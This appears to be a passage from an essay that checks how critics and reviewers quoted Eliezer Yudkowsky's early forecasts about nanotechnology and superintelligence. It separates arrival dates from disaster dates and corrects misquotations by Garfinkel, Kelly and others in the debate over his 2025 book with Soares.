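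Transformer's *Book Review*, on Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, compares Yudkowsky to a figure from Greek tragedy. He began by trying to build a general AI and switched to warning people when he saw that it might be deadly, but his warnings about AI's power proved "intoxicating" to some who heard them.

This version of the story is accurate, and it is more flattering than Garfinkel's because he finds a terrible flaw in his own plan. But it covers his change of mind about whether a superintelligence would be good and leaves out the dates he got wrong. Someone who knows only this version may assume that he has already dealt with all of his early errors.

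The science writer Adam Becker was far more hostile in his review of the book for The Atlantic, titled "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". In *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, Karpf called the review "wonderfully pointed" and joined Becker for a conversation about everything in the book that annoyed them.

The old forecasts are only limited evidence against the book. Yudkowsky and Soares give no date for superintelligence, so the failure of the 2005 to 2020 range doesn't contradict anything in the book. Yudkowsky's early record is relevant to their confidence that superintelligence would kill everyone, because he has been very sure before and wrong. But the record doesn't reflect on Soares, who had no part in those forecasts, and critics can't use it to identify which step of the argument fails.

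### Checking the quotations

Critics have sometimes made the old forecasts sound worse than they were, much as Kelly did when he recorded 2005, the year Yudkowsky hoped for, as a prediction. The phrase "no later than 2010" is the easiest to misuse. In the 1999 passage that Garfinkel quotes, Yudkowsky says that Eric Drexler expected nanotechnology in about 2013 and that his own guess would be no later than 2010. That guess was about when the technology would arrive. In September 1999, he gave a later date for the disaster itself, nanowar before 2015.

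It would therefore be wrong to write that he expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. That claim treats an arrival date as the date of the end of the world and puts the danger up to five years too early. It also leaves out the condition, since he hoped a superintelligence would come first and prevent the disaster. Even the disaster might not have been final, because in the same passage he allows for repeated cycles of "nanowar-and-regrowth" before civilisation either builds a superintelligence or dies out.

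Yudkowsky's dates also changed within the year. In January 1999 he called nanotechnology a wild card that could "stay unplayed or enter the game at any time". He already predicted that its first uses would be "entirely destructive" and that someone would reduce the Earth to grey goo, but he gave no year there.

In his post, Garfinkel distinguished the arrival of nanotechnology from its consequences, but he was less careful in the comments, where he said Yudkowsky had thought nanotechnology very likely to kill everyone within a decade. Yudkowsky's timeframe was closer to sixteen years, from 1999 to 2015.

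The forecast was wrong even when quoted correctly, because the kind of nanotechnology Yudkowsky feared did not arrive by 2010 or by 2015. But the correct quotation limits the known error to how soon people would develop it. His claim that they would then use it to destroy the world remains untested, because nobody has built it.

Boys Who Cried AI quotes him as giving nanotechnology a "greater than 70% chance" of arriving between 2003 and 2015 and predicting that it would kill everyone by default. The entry dates this to 1999. The figure fits the ranges in the Plan, but those ranges are safer to cite because their source is clear and they include his uncertainty.

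According to the same entry, the forecast was incorrect and Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that it was badly miscalibrated. His 2021 admission that his younger self had been plainly wrong is weaker than that, because someone can be wrong about a 70 percent forecast and still be well calibrated. Garfinkel and Habryka disagreed about whether he had recognised a problem with his confidence.

One of Garfinkel's own examples needs a similar correction. He wrote that Yudkowsky, when pressed by Hanson, had suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. But Hanson had brought up that figure, and Yudkowsky replied that it "doesn't sound right" unless it referred to the last stage, after an AI had nanotechnology. Yudkowsky expected "some number of years" of work before the AI reached a critical point. Garfinkel gave the full reply in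 a footnote and argued that even ten orders of magnitude with a delay would be an extreme prediction. He was right about that, but his main text left out the years of slower progress that Yudkowsky expected first.
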